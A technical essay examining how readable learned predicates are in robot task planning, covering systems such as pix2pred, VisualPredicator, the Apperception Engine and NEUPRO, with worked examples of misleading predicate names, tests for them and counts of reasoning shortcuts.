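| Formula | Read aloud | Intuitive name |
|---|---|---|
| `P3(?x:block) = not (?x.pose_z <= 0.875)` | The block's height is above 0.875 | Holding |
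| `P1(?x:block) = ?x.pose_z <= 0.875` | The block's height is at most 0.875 | NotHolding |
| `P4(?x:robot) = not (?x.fingers <= 0.5)` | The finger joint value is above 0.5 | HandEmpty |
| `P2(?y:block) = for all ?x:block, not On(?x, ?y)` | No block is on this block | NothingAbove |

So "Holding" tests a block's height and doesn't involve the hand, although every block has a grasp bit that could have been used directly. This is probably because the data contain only states between actions, when a held block is high in the air and all the others are lower. Height and grasp tests would then give the same result in every recorded state, and the system would keep whichever came first on its list.

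A developer can check the name in four steps:

1. Write down a condition that expresses the name. Here it is that the grasp bit is above 0.5.
2. Combine it with the formula to describe every disagreement. Either the height is above 0.875 and the grasp bit is off, or the height is at most 0.875 and the grasp bit is on.
3. Search the recorded states for either case. This will probably find nothing, for the reason above.
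4. Use the formula to work out which new states would disagree, and build them in the simulator.

The first kind of disagreement occurs when a block is high up but not held, such as the top block of a tall tower. Suppose the table is 0.2 units high and each block is 0.1 units tall. The centre of the $k$-th block in a tower is then at $0.2 + 0.1(k - 0.5)$, which is 0.85 for the seventh block and 0.95 for the eighth. The eighth block therefore counts as held even when the robot's hand is on the other side of the table. The training tasks had three or four blocks and the test tasks five or six, so with blocks of this size no experiment would have revealed the error. The developer can produce the second kind of disagreement by closing the gripper on a block that is still on the table.

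A reader can also see from the formula how planning would fail. The stacking operator predicts that the block will end up at or below 0.875. In the simulator, the eighth block on the tower ends up above that, so the planner rejects a valid move and never finds a way to build the tower.

The other names have exceptions too. If the robot misses a block and closes its fingers on nothing, its hand is empty but P4 is false. A cup on a block wouldn't make P2 false, because P2's formula refers only to blocks. P2 is also true of a block in the robot's hand, unlike the standard planning predicate "clear", which requires that nothing is on the block and that the robot isn't holding it.

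Ahmetoglu and colleagues had to test thousands of object pairs to find the exception to "larger than" in DeepSym's bit for pairs. With a readable formula, a line of arithmetic is enough, and it covers heights that nobody has simulated.

### Performance against hand-written predicates

Silver and colleagues tested the system in four simulated domains: PickPlace1D, Blocks, Tools and Painting. In Painting, a robot washes, dries and paints objects and puts them in a box or on a shelf. The table shows the share of new tasks solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten training runs with 50 test tasks each. The times are averages for solved tasks.

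| Domain | Learned formulas | Hand-written predicates | Goal predicates only | Formulas chosen for prediction | Neural network with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickPlace1D | 98.6% (0.006 s) | 98.4% (0.045 s) | 39.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Blocks | 98.4% (0.296 s) | 98.6% (0.251 s) | 3.2% | 19.0% | 27.8% |
| Painting | 100.0% (0.470 s) | 99.6% (0.464 s) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% |
| Tools | 96.8% (0.457 s) | 100.0% (0.491 s) | 0.0% | 26.2% | 25.6% |

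The fifth column gives the results when the system chose formulas only by how accurately they predicted the next symbolic state. In Blocks, the goal predicates and "Holding" already predict every recorded transition, so the search stopped there and never added "HandEmpty". Two other selection criteria did better but were unreliable. One that minimised the number of applicable operators matched the main method in Blocks but solved only 20.2% of the Painting tasks.

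The learned predicates are about as good as the hand-written ones, though learning takes much longer. The full training took about ten minutes for PickPlace1D, almost three hours for Blocks and around five hours each for Painting and Tools. With hand-written predicates, training never averaged more than ten minutes. The comparison also leaves out the human work of describing each domain, which had already been done because Silver and colleagues generated the demonstrations with a planner that used the hand-written predicates. In a new domain, the demonstrations would have to come from another source.

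### What readers can and can't learn from the definitions

Reading the predicate definitions can reveal limits that success rates don't show. In the printed Painting model, only one operator puts an object in a box, and it requires `P7()`, which means "for all objects and boxes, the object is not in the box". The planner can therefore never put a second object in a box. The system still solved every Painting task, so evidently none of them required this.

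Short formulas can also mislead. In the same model, `P19` is true of an object unless the object has the colour of every box. All the tasks had exactly one box, so `P19` amounted to "the wrong colour for the box". With two boxes of different colours, it would be true of every object.

The predicate `P15()` in the Tools model is harder to interpret. It means "not every nail is on every contraption", which is true whenever the task includes a nail, because a nail can be on only one contraption at a time and every task has at least two contraptions. P15 therefore doesn't show that a nail still needs placing, although its wording suggests this. The operator for picking up a hammer requires P15, probably because this keeps the search from considering hammers when the task has no nails.

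The number of predicates also makes the operators harder to read. The system invented about 18 for Painting and 21 for Tools on average, compared with four for Blocks. The grammar keeps each formula short, but the Painting operator for boxes has twelve preconditions for a reader to keep in mind at once. Some of these are redundant. For example, the operator requires both that no object is in any box and that this object is not in this box.

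The formulas are also only as clear as the features in them. `fingers` and `wetness` are easy to understand because engineers defined and named them. If the features were the outputs of an image encoder, a formula like `f17 <= 0.31` would be just as explicit but would explain nothing. Even a formula with named features may be hard to interpret. `P4` in Painting is true when an object's y coordinate is at most −0.306. Washing, drying and painting all require it, and putting the object away makes it false, so it probably means "not put away yet". A reader could not tell this from the formula without knowing where the shelf and the box are. On a real robot, a vision system would also have to estimate these coordinates, and reading the formula would not show whether the estimates were accurate.

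Thresholds raise a similar problem because they depend on the range of values in the demonstrations. A new set of demonstrations can move a predicate's boundary without changing its name.

Readers may also understand what a predicate means without knowing why it is there. When Silver and colleagues gave the planner a different method for estimating the distance to the goal, the system invented a predicate for "not on any block". Someone tidying up the model might well delete this predicate, even though it speeds up planning, because it looks redundant: a block that is not on another block must be on the table or in the robot's hand. With the invented predicates, the planner created about 122 states per task, compared with 3,883 with the hand-written ones. In a separate test with 36 blocks, a planner using predicates of this kind found a plan in 12.5 seconds, while one using the standard predicates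 found none in two hours.

### Predicates defined by regions of relative position

LAMP, the system in *From Reals to Logic and Back* (Shah, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), needs much less human input. It receives only a handful of recorded movements, each a series of positions for the robot and the objects, with no skills, goal predicates or labels. It invents both the predicates and the actions.

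LAMP looks at the position and orientation of one object relative to another, such as a gripper relative to a cup. It then finds regions of these relative poses that successful movements pass through unusually often for the region's size. Shah and colleagues call these relational critical regions and measure them roughly as

$$\text{criticality} = \frac{\text{share of movements that pass through the region}}{\text{share of the space that the region takes up}}$$

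If 90% of movements pass through a region that covers 1% of the space, the region's score is 90. If the same movements pass through a region that covers half the space, its score is only 1.8. Each critical region becomes a predicate that is true when the two objects' relative pose lies inside it. Moving into or out of a region becomes an action. One of these regions corresponds to "holding", because the gripper's pose relative to the cup is always similar during a grasp, wherever the cup is on the table.

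Shah and colleagues report that some of the invented predicates resemble familiar ones such as on(x, y), while others are specific to the robot and the task. They regard these specific predicates as an advantage, and point out that nobody has useful symbolic actions for a trailer truck parking itself.

To read one of these predicates, a person has to look at a region with three dimensions of position and three of orientation. A drawing makes this manageable for a simple grasp, much like the sampled pictures that Konidaris and colleagues used. But the region has no short formula, so a developer can't solve for disagreements as with "Holding". The region also depends on which successful movements were recorded. If every recorded grasp approached the cup from the right, a grasp from the left may fall outside the "holding" region even though the robot is holding the cup firmly.

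### Hidden predicates without a definition

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tests the Apperception Engine on simple sequences. The engine receives a short series of readings that someone has already made discrete, such as on(a) or off(b), and searches for the smallest set of rules and starting facts that reproduces them. To make the rules work, it may add hidden objects, as well as predicates that correspond to nothing in the sensor data. Evans and colleagues write that the resulting theories are "human-readable and hence verifiable".

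In their running example, sensors a and b each repeat the pattern on, on, off, but out of step with each other. Evans and colleagues give three theories that fit, with a cost based on length:

| What the theory adds | How it explains the readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates `p1`, `p2`, `p3` | Each sensor steps through three hidden states and is on in the first two | 16 |
| An unseen third sensor | The sensors form a ring, and each one copies its neighbour's last value | 12 |
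| Three hidden cells, two black and one white | The sensors move from cell to cell and are on in the black ones | 17 |

A person can follow all three theories and check that they reproduce the readings. But the theories predict the same readings forever, so watching the sensors for longer will never show which is right. The engine selects the second because it is the shortest. To test that choice, someone would have to intervene, for instance by forcing sensor a off for one step. Sensor b should then be off at the next step under the ring theory, but continue as before under the first theory.

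The predicate `p1` is therefore readable in a weaker sense than the height test in Blocks. Both have placeholder names, but the height test has a definition that anyone can apply to a single state, while `p1` has only a role in the rules, where it turns the sensor on and leads to `p2`. A sensor that is on could be in either state, and nobody can tell which without the reading before or after. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), an introduction to learning logical rules from examples, describes an invented predicate that is much easier to read. A program that knows only "mother" and "father" learns the rule for "grandparent" by inventing a predicate called `inv`, which holds when one person is the mother or father of another, so any reader can rename it "parent".

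Evans and colleagues do interpret their predicates by their role in the rules. For *Twinkle Twinkle Little Star*, the engine found one rule that sets a note to full volume when `p1` is true of it and another that lets the note fade when `p2` is true. They conclude that the two predicates record whether a note is being pressed. This interpretation fits the rules, but they designed the task and had already given the engine a type of object called "finger". *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) interprets a robot's invented predicates similarly. In its example, `P2_1` and `P2_2` must be true before the robot can drop an object, and the actions for gazing and walking make them true. A reader can learn the order of the actions from this, but not what the two predicates detect.

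The roles of invented predicates are harder to work out as theories grow. The Apperception Engine needed 16 rules with 44 conditions for a mazurka rhythm. Evans and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that programs with many invented predicates are less readable, though they expect them to remain easier to understand than a large array of numbers.

A readable theory can also be wrong. In 256 tests with rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, the engine always found a theory that fitted the data, but seven of those theories predicted the next step incorrectly. The engine predicted the next step correctly for 22 of 30 rhythms and tunes and 23 of 30 letter sequences. A standard recurrent neural network was correct in no more than 19% of cases in any of the three groups, but it had only one short sequence to learn from each time.

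Experiments have produced mixed results on how much predicate names matter. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues found in 2018 that both anonymous predicates and program complexity affected how well people understood logic programs. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes an earlier study in which people answered questions about a family tree using definitions of relations such as "grandfather", and weren't consistently faster when the predicates had meaningful names. Family relations may be a special case, though, because people already know the concepts and can recognise them from the definitions, whereas they have no existing concept for a predicate like `p1`.

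## Predicates named by a vision-language model

Developers can use a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, to create predicates that have descriptive names from the start, unlike placeholders such as `p1` that someone has to name afterwards. The model first proposes a phrase such as `NoObjectsOnTop(?table)`. Later it receives the phrase with a camera image and answers true or false, which becomes the predicate's value.

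In *From Pixels to Predicates*, Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe pix2pred, a system that works this way, which they tested in simulation and on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. People still supply a good deal of knowledge by giving the robot skills with descriptive names, such as "dump contents onto floor", writing a short description of each relevant object, and providing predicates for stating goals.

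### From a demonstration to a named predicate

In the Cleanup domain, Spot wipes tables and puts things into bins. Athalye and colleagues recorded six demonstrations as images from the viewpoint of the person doing the task. In four of them, the person removes an object from a table, picks up an eraser and wipes off marker scribbles. In the other two, the person tips an object out of a narrow bin and puts it into another bin. Nobody tells the system that a table has to be clear before wiping. It gets to that predicate in four steps:

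1. For each demonstration, the vision-language model receives the images in order, the names of the skills that the person used and the descriptions of the objects. The prompt asks for every statement that might matter, along with synonyms and antonyms.
2. A program deletes statements about objects that don't exist and replaces particular objects with variables. "Nothing is on the play table" would become `NoObjectsOnTop(?table)`.
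3. The model labels each statement true, false or unknown at every point in the demonstrations. The program treats "unknown" as false.
4. A search adds one predicate at a time and keeps those that reduce the estimated planning time, as in the system of Silver and colleagues. It learns operators from the labels as it goes.

In most domains the vision-language model proposed more than 100 different predicates. With Spot it sometimes proposed over 1,000 statements, which made the search so slow that the researchers limited its proposals to 25 per demonstration. The printed Cleanup model keeps six predicates.

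The synonyms are useful because the model labels them differently. In one example from a simulated burger kitchen, when the robot has just picked up a bun, the model labels `empty(robot)` false but `available(robot)` and `free(robot)` unknown. A person might treat all three as the same idea, but only the first has labels that help a planner. The search can keep whichever wording the model labels most reliably.

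The operator learner also tolerates some wrong labels. In simulation, a predicate counts as a precondition if it was true in at least 80% of the matching transitions, and the program discards any operator that covers less than 5% of a skill's recorded uses. With Spot, the thresholds were 100% and 40%.

### `NoObjectsOnTop` in a plan

This table puts the five learned Cleanup operators into words:

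| Skill | Required beforehand | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dump a bin | Hand empty, object in the bin | The object is on the floor and no longer in the bin |
| Pick up from a table | Hand empty, object on the table | The robot holds the object, and `NoObjectsOnTop` becomes true of the table |
| Pick up from the floor | Hand empty, object on the floor | The robot holds the object |
| Put in a bin | Holding the object | The object is in the bin and the hand is empty |
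| Wipe a table | Holding an eraser, `NoObjectsOnTop` true of the table | The table is free of scribbles |

In one test, the eraser started in a bin and another object was on the table. The goal was a clean table with the eraser back in the bin. The operators allow a six-step plan: dump the bin, pick up the object on the table, put it in the bin, pick up the eraser, wipe the table and put the eraser in the bin. No demonstration contained this sequence. The planner includes the second step only because wiping requires `NoObjectsOnTop`.

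The operator for picking things up has a flaw that is easy to miss because the predicate's name is so clear. It predicts that removing one object leaves the table empty, however many others are on it. If a cup and a book are on the table, the planner will expect to be able to wipe after removing the cup. A robot that carries out the whole plan without looking again will then wipe around the book, or into it. One that relabels the scene after each action can notice the book and make a new plan, provided that the label is right. (Spot did replan in some of the demonstrations on the real robot.)

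The operator probably looks like this because picking something up usually cleared the table in the demonstrations. The 40% threshold may also have contributed. Only five operators are printed, but they are numbered 0 to 7, so the program discarded at least three, one of which may have described a table that still had something on it. Athalye and colleagues' test tasks don't seem to include wiping a table with several objects in the way.

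### Success rates and the value of selection

Athalye and colleagues compared pix2pred with ViLa, a method in which a vision-language model chooses the skills directly, without predicates. In the tests with Spot, ViLa also received the demonstrations. Each domain had five kinds of new task (new objects, a new room, more objects and two new goals), with three starting states each. A trial counted as a success if the system produced a correct plan, so the figures leave out failures of grasping or movement.

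| Domain | Demonstrations | pix2pred | ViLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 6 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Juice (operating a juicer) | 10 | 10 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The simulated tests used three demonstrations for boiling a kettle, five for making coffee and twelve for each of three burger tasks. Pix2pred did better than earlier methods on four of the five task sets. On the kettle task, which needs only two actions, ViLa did about as well when it had the demonstrations. In the burger tasks, about half the tests began with the robot already holding something, which never happened in training. ViLa then tried to pick up another object without putting the first one down, while pix2pred had a predicate for an empty hand and planned correctly.

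Two further comparisons test the selection step. When the researchers skipped it and used every proposed predicate, the system failed completely because it learned operators that fitted only the demonstrations. When the vision-language model selected the predicates, the system consistently performed worse than with the search. In the burger domain, the model chose sensible predicates such as `Cooked` and `Chopped`, but also `Raw`, `Whole` and `Available`, which were redundant or had inconsistent labels. It is evidently better at proposing predicates than at selecting those it can label reliably.

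Athalye and colleagues inspected the failures by hand and attributed all of those with Spot, and most of those in simulation, to predicates that the model labelled wrongly at test time. The failures don't give an error rate for the labels, because a wrong label that didn't affect the plan would have gone unnoticed. They don't report how often the model's labels agree with a person's.

In the juicer task, the model could not reliably label whether a cup was under a particular valve, even when the researchers tried different names for the predicate (`UnderWasteValve`, `ReadyToReceiveWaste` and `WithinWasteRegion`). They solved this by marking the two regions on the table, so the learned predicate `InsideWasteValveRegion` may depend on the markings. If someone moved the juicer but not the markings, the model might still label a cup in the marked region as being in the right place. The tests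 with Spot used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is old by 2026 standards, and a newer model might not need the markings.

### Predicates written as code

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar et al., 2025) describes a simulated robot that learns by making plans and trying them, without demonstrations. A vision-language model writes each of the robot's predicates as a short Python program. The program can read named features, such as the position of the robot's fingers, combine other predicates, or send a vision-language model a cropped image and a statement to evaluate.

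Early in training, there may be no successful plans to estimate planning time from. The system therefore scores a set of predicates by how well the resulting operators separate successful attempts from failed ones, and favours small sets. Once it has enough successful plans, it switches to Silver and colleagues' criterion. In one run of the Coffee domain, the number of failed plans fell from 800 to zero over eight rounds, by which point the system was using nine predicates selected from 46 candidates.

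The table gives the share of new tasks solved, averaged over five runs with 50 test tasks each. In the features-only version, the programs could not query a vision-language model or build on other predicates.

| Domain | Training tasks | Full system | Features only | Hand-written predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover (put blocks on targets) | 5 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blocks | 20 | 96.0% | 7.2% | 94.0% |
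| Cover Heavy (some blocks too heavy to lift) | 10 | 97.0% | 46.0% | 100.0% |
| Coffee | 5 | 65.3% | 68.0% | 99.3% |
| Balance (start a machine by balancing two plates) | 10 | 100.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% |

Liang and colleagues describe these solve rates as near-perfect, which doesn't fit Coffee, where the full system did no better than the version without vision queries. Silver and colleagues' formulas did well without vision in a domain similar to Blocks, so the large gap in Blocks doesn't show that the task needs vision. Liang and colleagues suspect that long lists of feature values overwhelmed the model that wrote the programs. They did not test the system without its selection step.

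How much a person can learn from such a predicate depends on where its program gets the answer:

| Predicate | How the program decides | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| `BlocksDistributedEvenly` | Counts the blocks on each plate using other predicates | The whole rule, including that two empty plates count as even |
| `JugTilted` | Tests whether one rotation value is more than 0.1 from zero | The whole rule, for anyone who knows what the value measures |
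| `Holding` | Returns false if the fingers are open, and otherwise asks a vision-language model | Only the first half |
| `NoObjectsOnTop` (pix2pred) | Asks a vision-language model | Only the wording of the question |

In the last two rows, a network with a very large number of unnamed internal values makes the final decision. The model can explain each answer, and pix2pred asks it to, but the explanation is output from the same network and may not describe how it reached the label.

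Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *ExoPredicator* to events that continue without the robot, such as water heating or dominoes falling. They simplified perception by giving the programs all the object features they needed, so the predicates don't depend on a network's reading of an image. In the prompts, they asked for predicates that an outside observer could label from those features, and prohibited most tests based on positions or angles.

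The system began with one or two training tasks in each of five simulated domains and one demonstration of each task. It then solved nearly all new tasks that involved making coffee, toppling dominoes or blowing a ball through a maze with fans, and over 80% of those that involved boiling water or watering plants. The five domains don't test perception, and the ablations remove parts of the rule learning but keep the selection of predicates.

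One failure shows the advantage of readable rules. In the boiling task, water spills if the tap is on and there is either no jug under it or a full one. The system learned only the rule for a missing jug. Someone who knows how taps work can find this omission by reading the rules, without running a test.

### How a useful predicate gets the wrong name

These models look readable immediately because the vision-language model learned its vocabulary from text that people wrote. But the search in pix2pred selects predicates by their labels, so a predicate with a misleading name scores as well as one with the same labels and a good name.

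The burger models show this clearly. In all three, the robot needs to know whether its hand is free, and the search found a different predicate for it each time:

| Task set | Selected predicate |
|---|---|
| More Burger Stacks | `empty_hands0(?robot)` |
| Bigger Burger | `?robot.fingers <= 0.5` |
| Combo Burger | `clear5(?robot)` |

The number at the end of a name only distinguishes predicates that share a name but apply to different types of object. In the Combo Burger model, `clear5` becomes false when the robot picks something up and true again when it puts it down, so it works as "hand empty". The researchers also supplied a predicate called `Clear`, which is true when nothing is on top of an object. The operators apply `Clear` to the robot too, so while the robot is holding a patty, `Clear(robot)` is true even though `clear5(robot)` is false. A person reading the file will almost certainly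 confuse the two.

The formula in the second row is also easy to misread, because a finger value of at most 0.5 here means that the hand is free, whereas in Silver and colleagues' Blocks domain a value above 0.5 meant that.

Pix2pred's coffee model contains a subtler case, `CupReceivingLiquid`. In the rules, it becomes true of a cup when the robot pours into it and stays true until the robot pours into another, so it marks the cup the robot filled last. The name is accurate if the jug is still tipped over the cup when the pouring skill ends, but not if the robot has already moved the jug away.

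In the same model, `JugFilled` becomes false after the first cup, although the robot then fills a second cup from the same jug. The operator for the second cup requires another cup to be "receiving liquid", which in practice shows that the robot is in the middle of serving, but it doesn't require a filled jug. Someone who took the names literally would therefore conclude that the robot can pour from an empty jug.

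A predicate defined in code can also have the wrong name. The `JugTilted` program in VisualPredicator includes a comment based on the assumption that a rotation of zero means upright. But jugs in that domain start on the table at random rotations, and the robot has a Twist skill that turns a jug so that the gripper can pick it up. The learned operator for Twist makes `JugUpright` true. `JugUpright` therefore probably means that the handle faces the right way, in which case a jug can stand upright while the predicate is false. A reader can discover the problem by looking up what the rotation value measures, but can't do this when the whole test is a question to a network.

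Sometimes the name describes the labels well but the operator depends on a coincidence. In the heavy-block domain, the printed operator for picking up a block requires `IsBlack`, because the black blocks were light and the white ones too heavy. The name is accurate, but the planner uses the predicate as a test of weight and would try to lift a heavy black block. (This is close to what researchers call a reasoning shortcut, a wrong grounding that still makes the rules give the right answers on the training data.)

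The researchers originally planned to use wood and metal blocks in this domain. The model proposed `IsWood` and `IsMetal` but could not label them consistently enough. Black and white blocks also caused trouble, and the researchers finally switched to green and red, so the printed operator probably comes from an earlier version. In Coffee, they gave up on having the model judge whether the jug was full and supplied that predicate themselves.

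The juicer model has similar coincidences. Its operator for putting a container in the waste region requires `IsPlastic`, so the planner would never use a glass there. Several operators also require the juicer to be `Functional`. A camera can't normally show whether a juicer works, but the vision-language model can still output "true" every time, which fits any demonstrations in which the juicer worked.

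### Testing a name

The most direct test is to have people label new scenes and compare their answers with the model's. The scenes should come from the robot's own cameras, since pix2pred's training images came from a person's viewpoint. The test should also use the same prompts as the working robot, because Athalye and colleagues asked the model to double-check its labels during training but not at test time. The labels the robot plans with may therefore be worse than the ones the system learned from.

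False positives and false negatives need separate counts. If a table is clear in only one scene out of ten, a classifier that always answers "false" is right 90% of the time but useless for planning. "Unknown" answers should also be counted separately, because the program converts them to "false", which makes them indistinguishable from real negative answers.

A predicate with no errors in 30 scenes could still be wrong about 10% of the time. Small error rates matter because a planner needs many labels at once. If a plan depends on ten labels, each correct 95% of the time with independent errors, all ten will be correct only about 60% of the time.

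Pix2pred's pool of synonyms and antonyms allows developers to check the model's labels without human labels. If the model labels both `cooked(patty1)` and `uncooked(patty1)` true in the same scene, at least one label is wrong. Developers could count such contradictions in data they already have. Consistent labels can still be wrong, though, because the model can make the same mistake in both.

A more demanding test is to search for scenes where the model's label doesn't match the predicate's name. For `NoObjectsOnTop`, a tester might put a sheet of paper, a clear glass or a tablecloth on the table, or hang something just above it. The labels for these scenes would show what the model classifies as an object and as "on top".

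The tester should also vary the history supplied with the image. After the first step, both pix2pred and VisualPredicator give the model the previous image, the previous label and the skill the robot just used. Pix2pred also prompts the model to describe the skill's expected effects before it examines the images. Athalye and colleagues found that these descriptions made the labels much more accurate. But with this history, two identical scenes can get different labels, and the model may output the expected result of a skill that failed. One test is to give the model the same image as "before" and "after", name the skill as "pick up the cup", and check whether `NoObjectsOnTop` changes from false to true.

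A developer can learn different things by replacing a predicate's name with a neutral token, depending on where they replace it. If they change `NoObjectsOnTop` to `q4` throughout the planning file and keep the old labels, the plans stay the same, but readers can no longer use their knowledge of tables to fill gaps in the rules. This makes it easier to notice a flaw in the operator for picking things up, which makes `q4` true of a table when any object is taken off it, even if others remain.

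If the developer changes the predicate's name in the question put to the vision-language model, the predicate stops working, because the name was its only definition. DeepSym's codes differ in that their names played no part in their grounding. A better version of the test replaces the name with a token and a written definition, such as "`q4(x)` is true when no object rests on the surface of x". If the vision-language model's labels change, it was using associations of the original name that the definition leaves out. The developer can then decide which version is right and keep the definition as part of the model.

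Renaming a predicate that is entirely code doesn't change its labels, but it can change which rules the system learns. ExoPredicator gives a language model a list of named predicates and asks it to use common sense to suggest which ones could be conditions for an event. A statistical score then chooses among the suggestions. If a misleading name leads the model to leave out the true condition, the score can't select it. Rerunning the learning with neutral names would show how much the learned rules depend on the names rather than the data.

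## Readable safety rules over learned predicates

Systems like pix2pred learn their rules from data. Where safety is at stake, developers may prefer to write the rules themselves and have the robot learn only to recognise the predicates in them. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, NEUPRO, in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*. Under one of its rules, a scene is unsafe if the robot is holding a sharp object close to a person. The rules are in first-order logic, which has variables for objects, so the same rule covers scissors and knives. Ye and colleagues think the responsible institution must decide what counts as safe, so they leave the rules to domain experts.

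Anyone can read such a rule because people chose ordinary names for its predicates. But the network never receives a definition of a predicate like "close". It learns from labels on the whole rule, and it can fit those labels with predicates that don't match their names.

### How a label on a rule trains a predicate

NEUPRO turns a camera image into a score for each rule in three steps:

1. Grounding DINO, an existing network that finds objects in an image from their names, produces a list of numbers for each object.
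2. A small network takes the numbers for the relevant objects and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for each statement, such as `holding(robot, scissors)`.
3. A program combines these values as the rule prescribes. "Not" turns a value $x$ into $1 - x$, and "and" multiplies values. If the rule applies to several objects, a smooth version of the maximum combines their results:

$$\text{softor}_\gamma(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i} \exp(x_i/\gamma)$$

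The smaller the positive number $\gamma$, the closer the result is to the largest value. Every step is differentiable, so training can trace an error in the rule's score back to the predicates. The loss is the usual one for yes/no answers, restricted to the rules that apply to each image:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(t,i) \in A} \log q_{t,i}$$

Here $A$ contains every pair of an image $t$ and a rule $i$ that applies to it. $q_{t,i}$ is the probability the system assigns to the correct label, which is the rule's score if the label is 1 and one minus the score if the label is 0.

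Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for "the robot is holding the scissors" and 0.8 for "the scissors are close to a person". Multiplying them gives an "unsafe" score of 0.72. Training raises both values if the label is "unsafe" and lowers both if it is "safe", even when only one of them is wrong. For example, when the scissors lie beside a person and the robot's hand is empty, "close" is true, but training still lowers its value. Other images have to correct this, and they can do so only if their labels depend on whether the scissors are close to a person.

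Ye and colleagues chose this method because labelling every predicate for every object would take too much work. They argue that rule labels or partial predicate labels are enough to guide the network, and that "the learned predicates remain interpretable and reusable" as a result.

### NEUPRO's results

To test the system, Ye and colleagues collected REASON, a set of images of a real robot with labels for predicates and rules. The table shows how often each method correctly classified a scene as safe or unsafe, averaged over five test groups. The direct classifier uses a separate network for each task and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" without predicates. Qwen3.5 is a vision-language model with nine billion parameters.

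| Task | NEUPRO | Direct classifier | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Cabinet | 96% | 96% | 62% |
| Near | 99% | 79% | 39% |
| Above | 100% | 98% | 78% |
| Collision | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Close | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Pointing | 92% | 86% | 77% |
| All tasks together | 92% | not tested | 55% |

Adding the rules to Qwen3.5's prompt left its score on all tasks together at 55%. NEUPRO's joint score is 92%, lower than the 98% average of its seven separate scores.

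These figures are good evidence that NEUPRO classifies scenes well, but weak evidence about its predicates. The direct classifier has no predicates and still averages 91% over the same tasks, so a network can evidently get most of these labels right without separating "holding" from "close".

Ye and colleagues also tested eight predicates directly, and NEUPRO was more accurate than both vision-language models they compared it with. But they used only five test images per predicate. If each image counts as one trial, a predicate that is right on all five could still be wrong on up to 45% of new images (at 95% confidence).

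In another test, whether a position was safe depended on the object. Holding a cup above a laptop was unsafe, for instance, but holding a towel there was safe. NEUPRO got every case right, while Qwen3.5 was right for 96% of the soft objects and none of the hard ones. NEUPRO's advantage here comes partly from people, who supplied the facts about which objects are hard or sharp. If an object is missing from those facts, the rule can miss the danger, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

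### Counting the groundings that fit the labels

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong groundings that fit every training label. The NEUPRO paper doesn't cite this work, although it applies directly to predicates learned from rule labels.

Suppose the rule is "unsafe if fragile or hot" and the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe". An object has one of four true states: neither, fragile only, hot only, or both. The network outputs true or false for each predicate, so it also has four possible outputs. If it gives the same output for every object in the same state, its grounding is a mapping from true states to outputs.

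| True state | Label | Outputs that give this label |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | safe | neither |
| Fragile only | unsafe | fragile only, hot only, both |
| Hot only | unsafe | fragile only, hot only, both |
| Both | unsafe | fragile only, hot only, both |

The number of mappings that fit every label is 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. One is the intended grounding, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one of these, the network outputs "fragile only" for every unsafe object. The rule then gives the right answer every time, but it classes a hot steel pan as unsafe because the pan is "fragile". The learned "fragile" isn't aligned with the human concept, because heating an object can switch it on.

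In general, the count is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every true state } g \text{ in the training data}\}$$

where $\alpha$ is a mapping, $\beta$ is the rule, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}$ contributes 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the training data include every state and $M$ states share a label, they multiply the count by $M^M$. A rule with four alternative conditions has 15 unsafe states, so about 4 × 10¹⁷ mappings fit its labels.

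A rule that joins its conditions with "and" has the same problem. "Unsafe if holding and close" has one unsafe state and three safe ones, which again gives 27 mappings. More images don't help, because the count already assumes that the training data include all four states. New kinds of label do help:

| Labels available | Any mapping | Different output for each state | Each predicate depends only on its own property |
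|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Unsafe, "fragile and hot" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe, fragile | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Unsafe, "fragile and hot", fragile | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Labels for "fragile and hot" determine the output for objects that are both. The network can still output either "fragile only" or "hot only" for each of the two other unsafe states, so four mappings are possible. One is correct, and one swaps the two names, which a developer could repair by swapping them back. The other two give the same output to objects that are only fragile and objects that are only hot, so renaming can't separate them.

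Adding labels for "fragile" leaves only the intended mapping. With labels for "fragile" but not for "fragile and hot", four mappings would remain, so labelling one predicate perfectly doesn't guarantee that the other is right. The network would be right about "hot" for objects that aren't fragile, but it could output either value for "hot" when an object is fragile, because fragile objects are unsafe whether or not they are hot.

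The last two columns show the effect of limiting the learner. If it must give each state a different output, it can only shuffle the outputs for the three unsafe states, which leaves six mappings. If each predicate can depend only on its own property, one mapping is left. The rule gives the right answer for an object that is neither fragile nor hot only if both predicates are false, so each predicate must be false whenever its property is absent. For an object that is only fragile, "hot" is therefore false, and the rule gives the right answer only if "fragile" is true. By the same argument, "hot" must be true for a hot object.

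This strict limit depends on varied data. If fragile and hot always occurred together in training, three mappings would fit, including one in which "hot" is never true. The limit is also hard to impose on two properties of one object, because the image of a pan contains evidence about both. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of research on shortcuts, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out that separate processing makes sense only when the input contains independent objects. NEUPRO's use of object features may prevent some mixing, since "holding" and "close" concern different pairs of objects.

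### Shortcuts in trained networks

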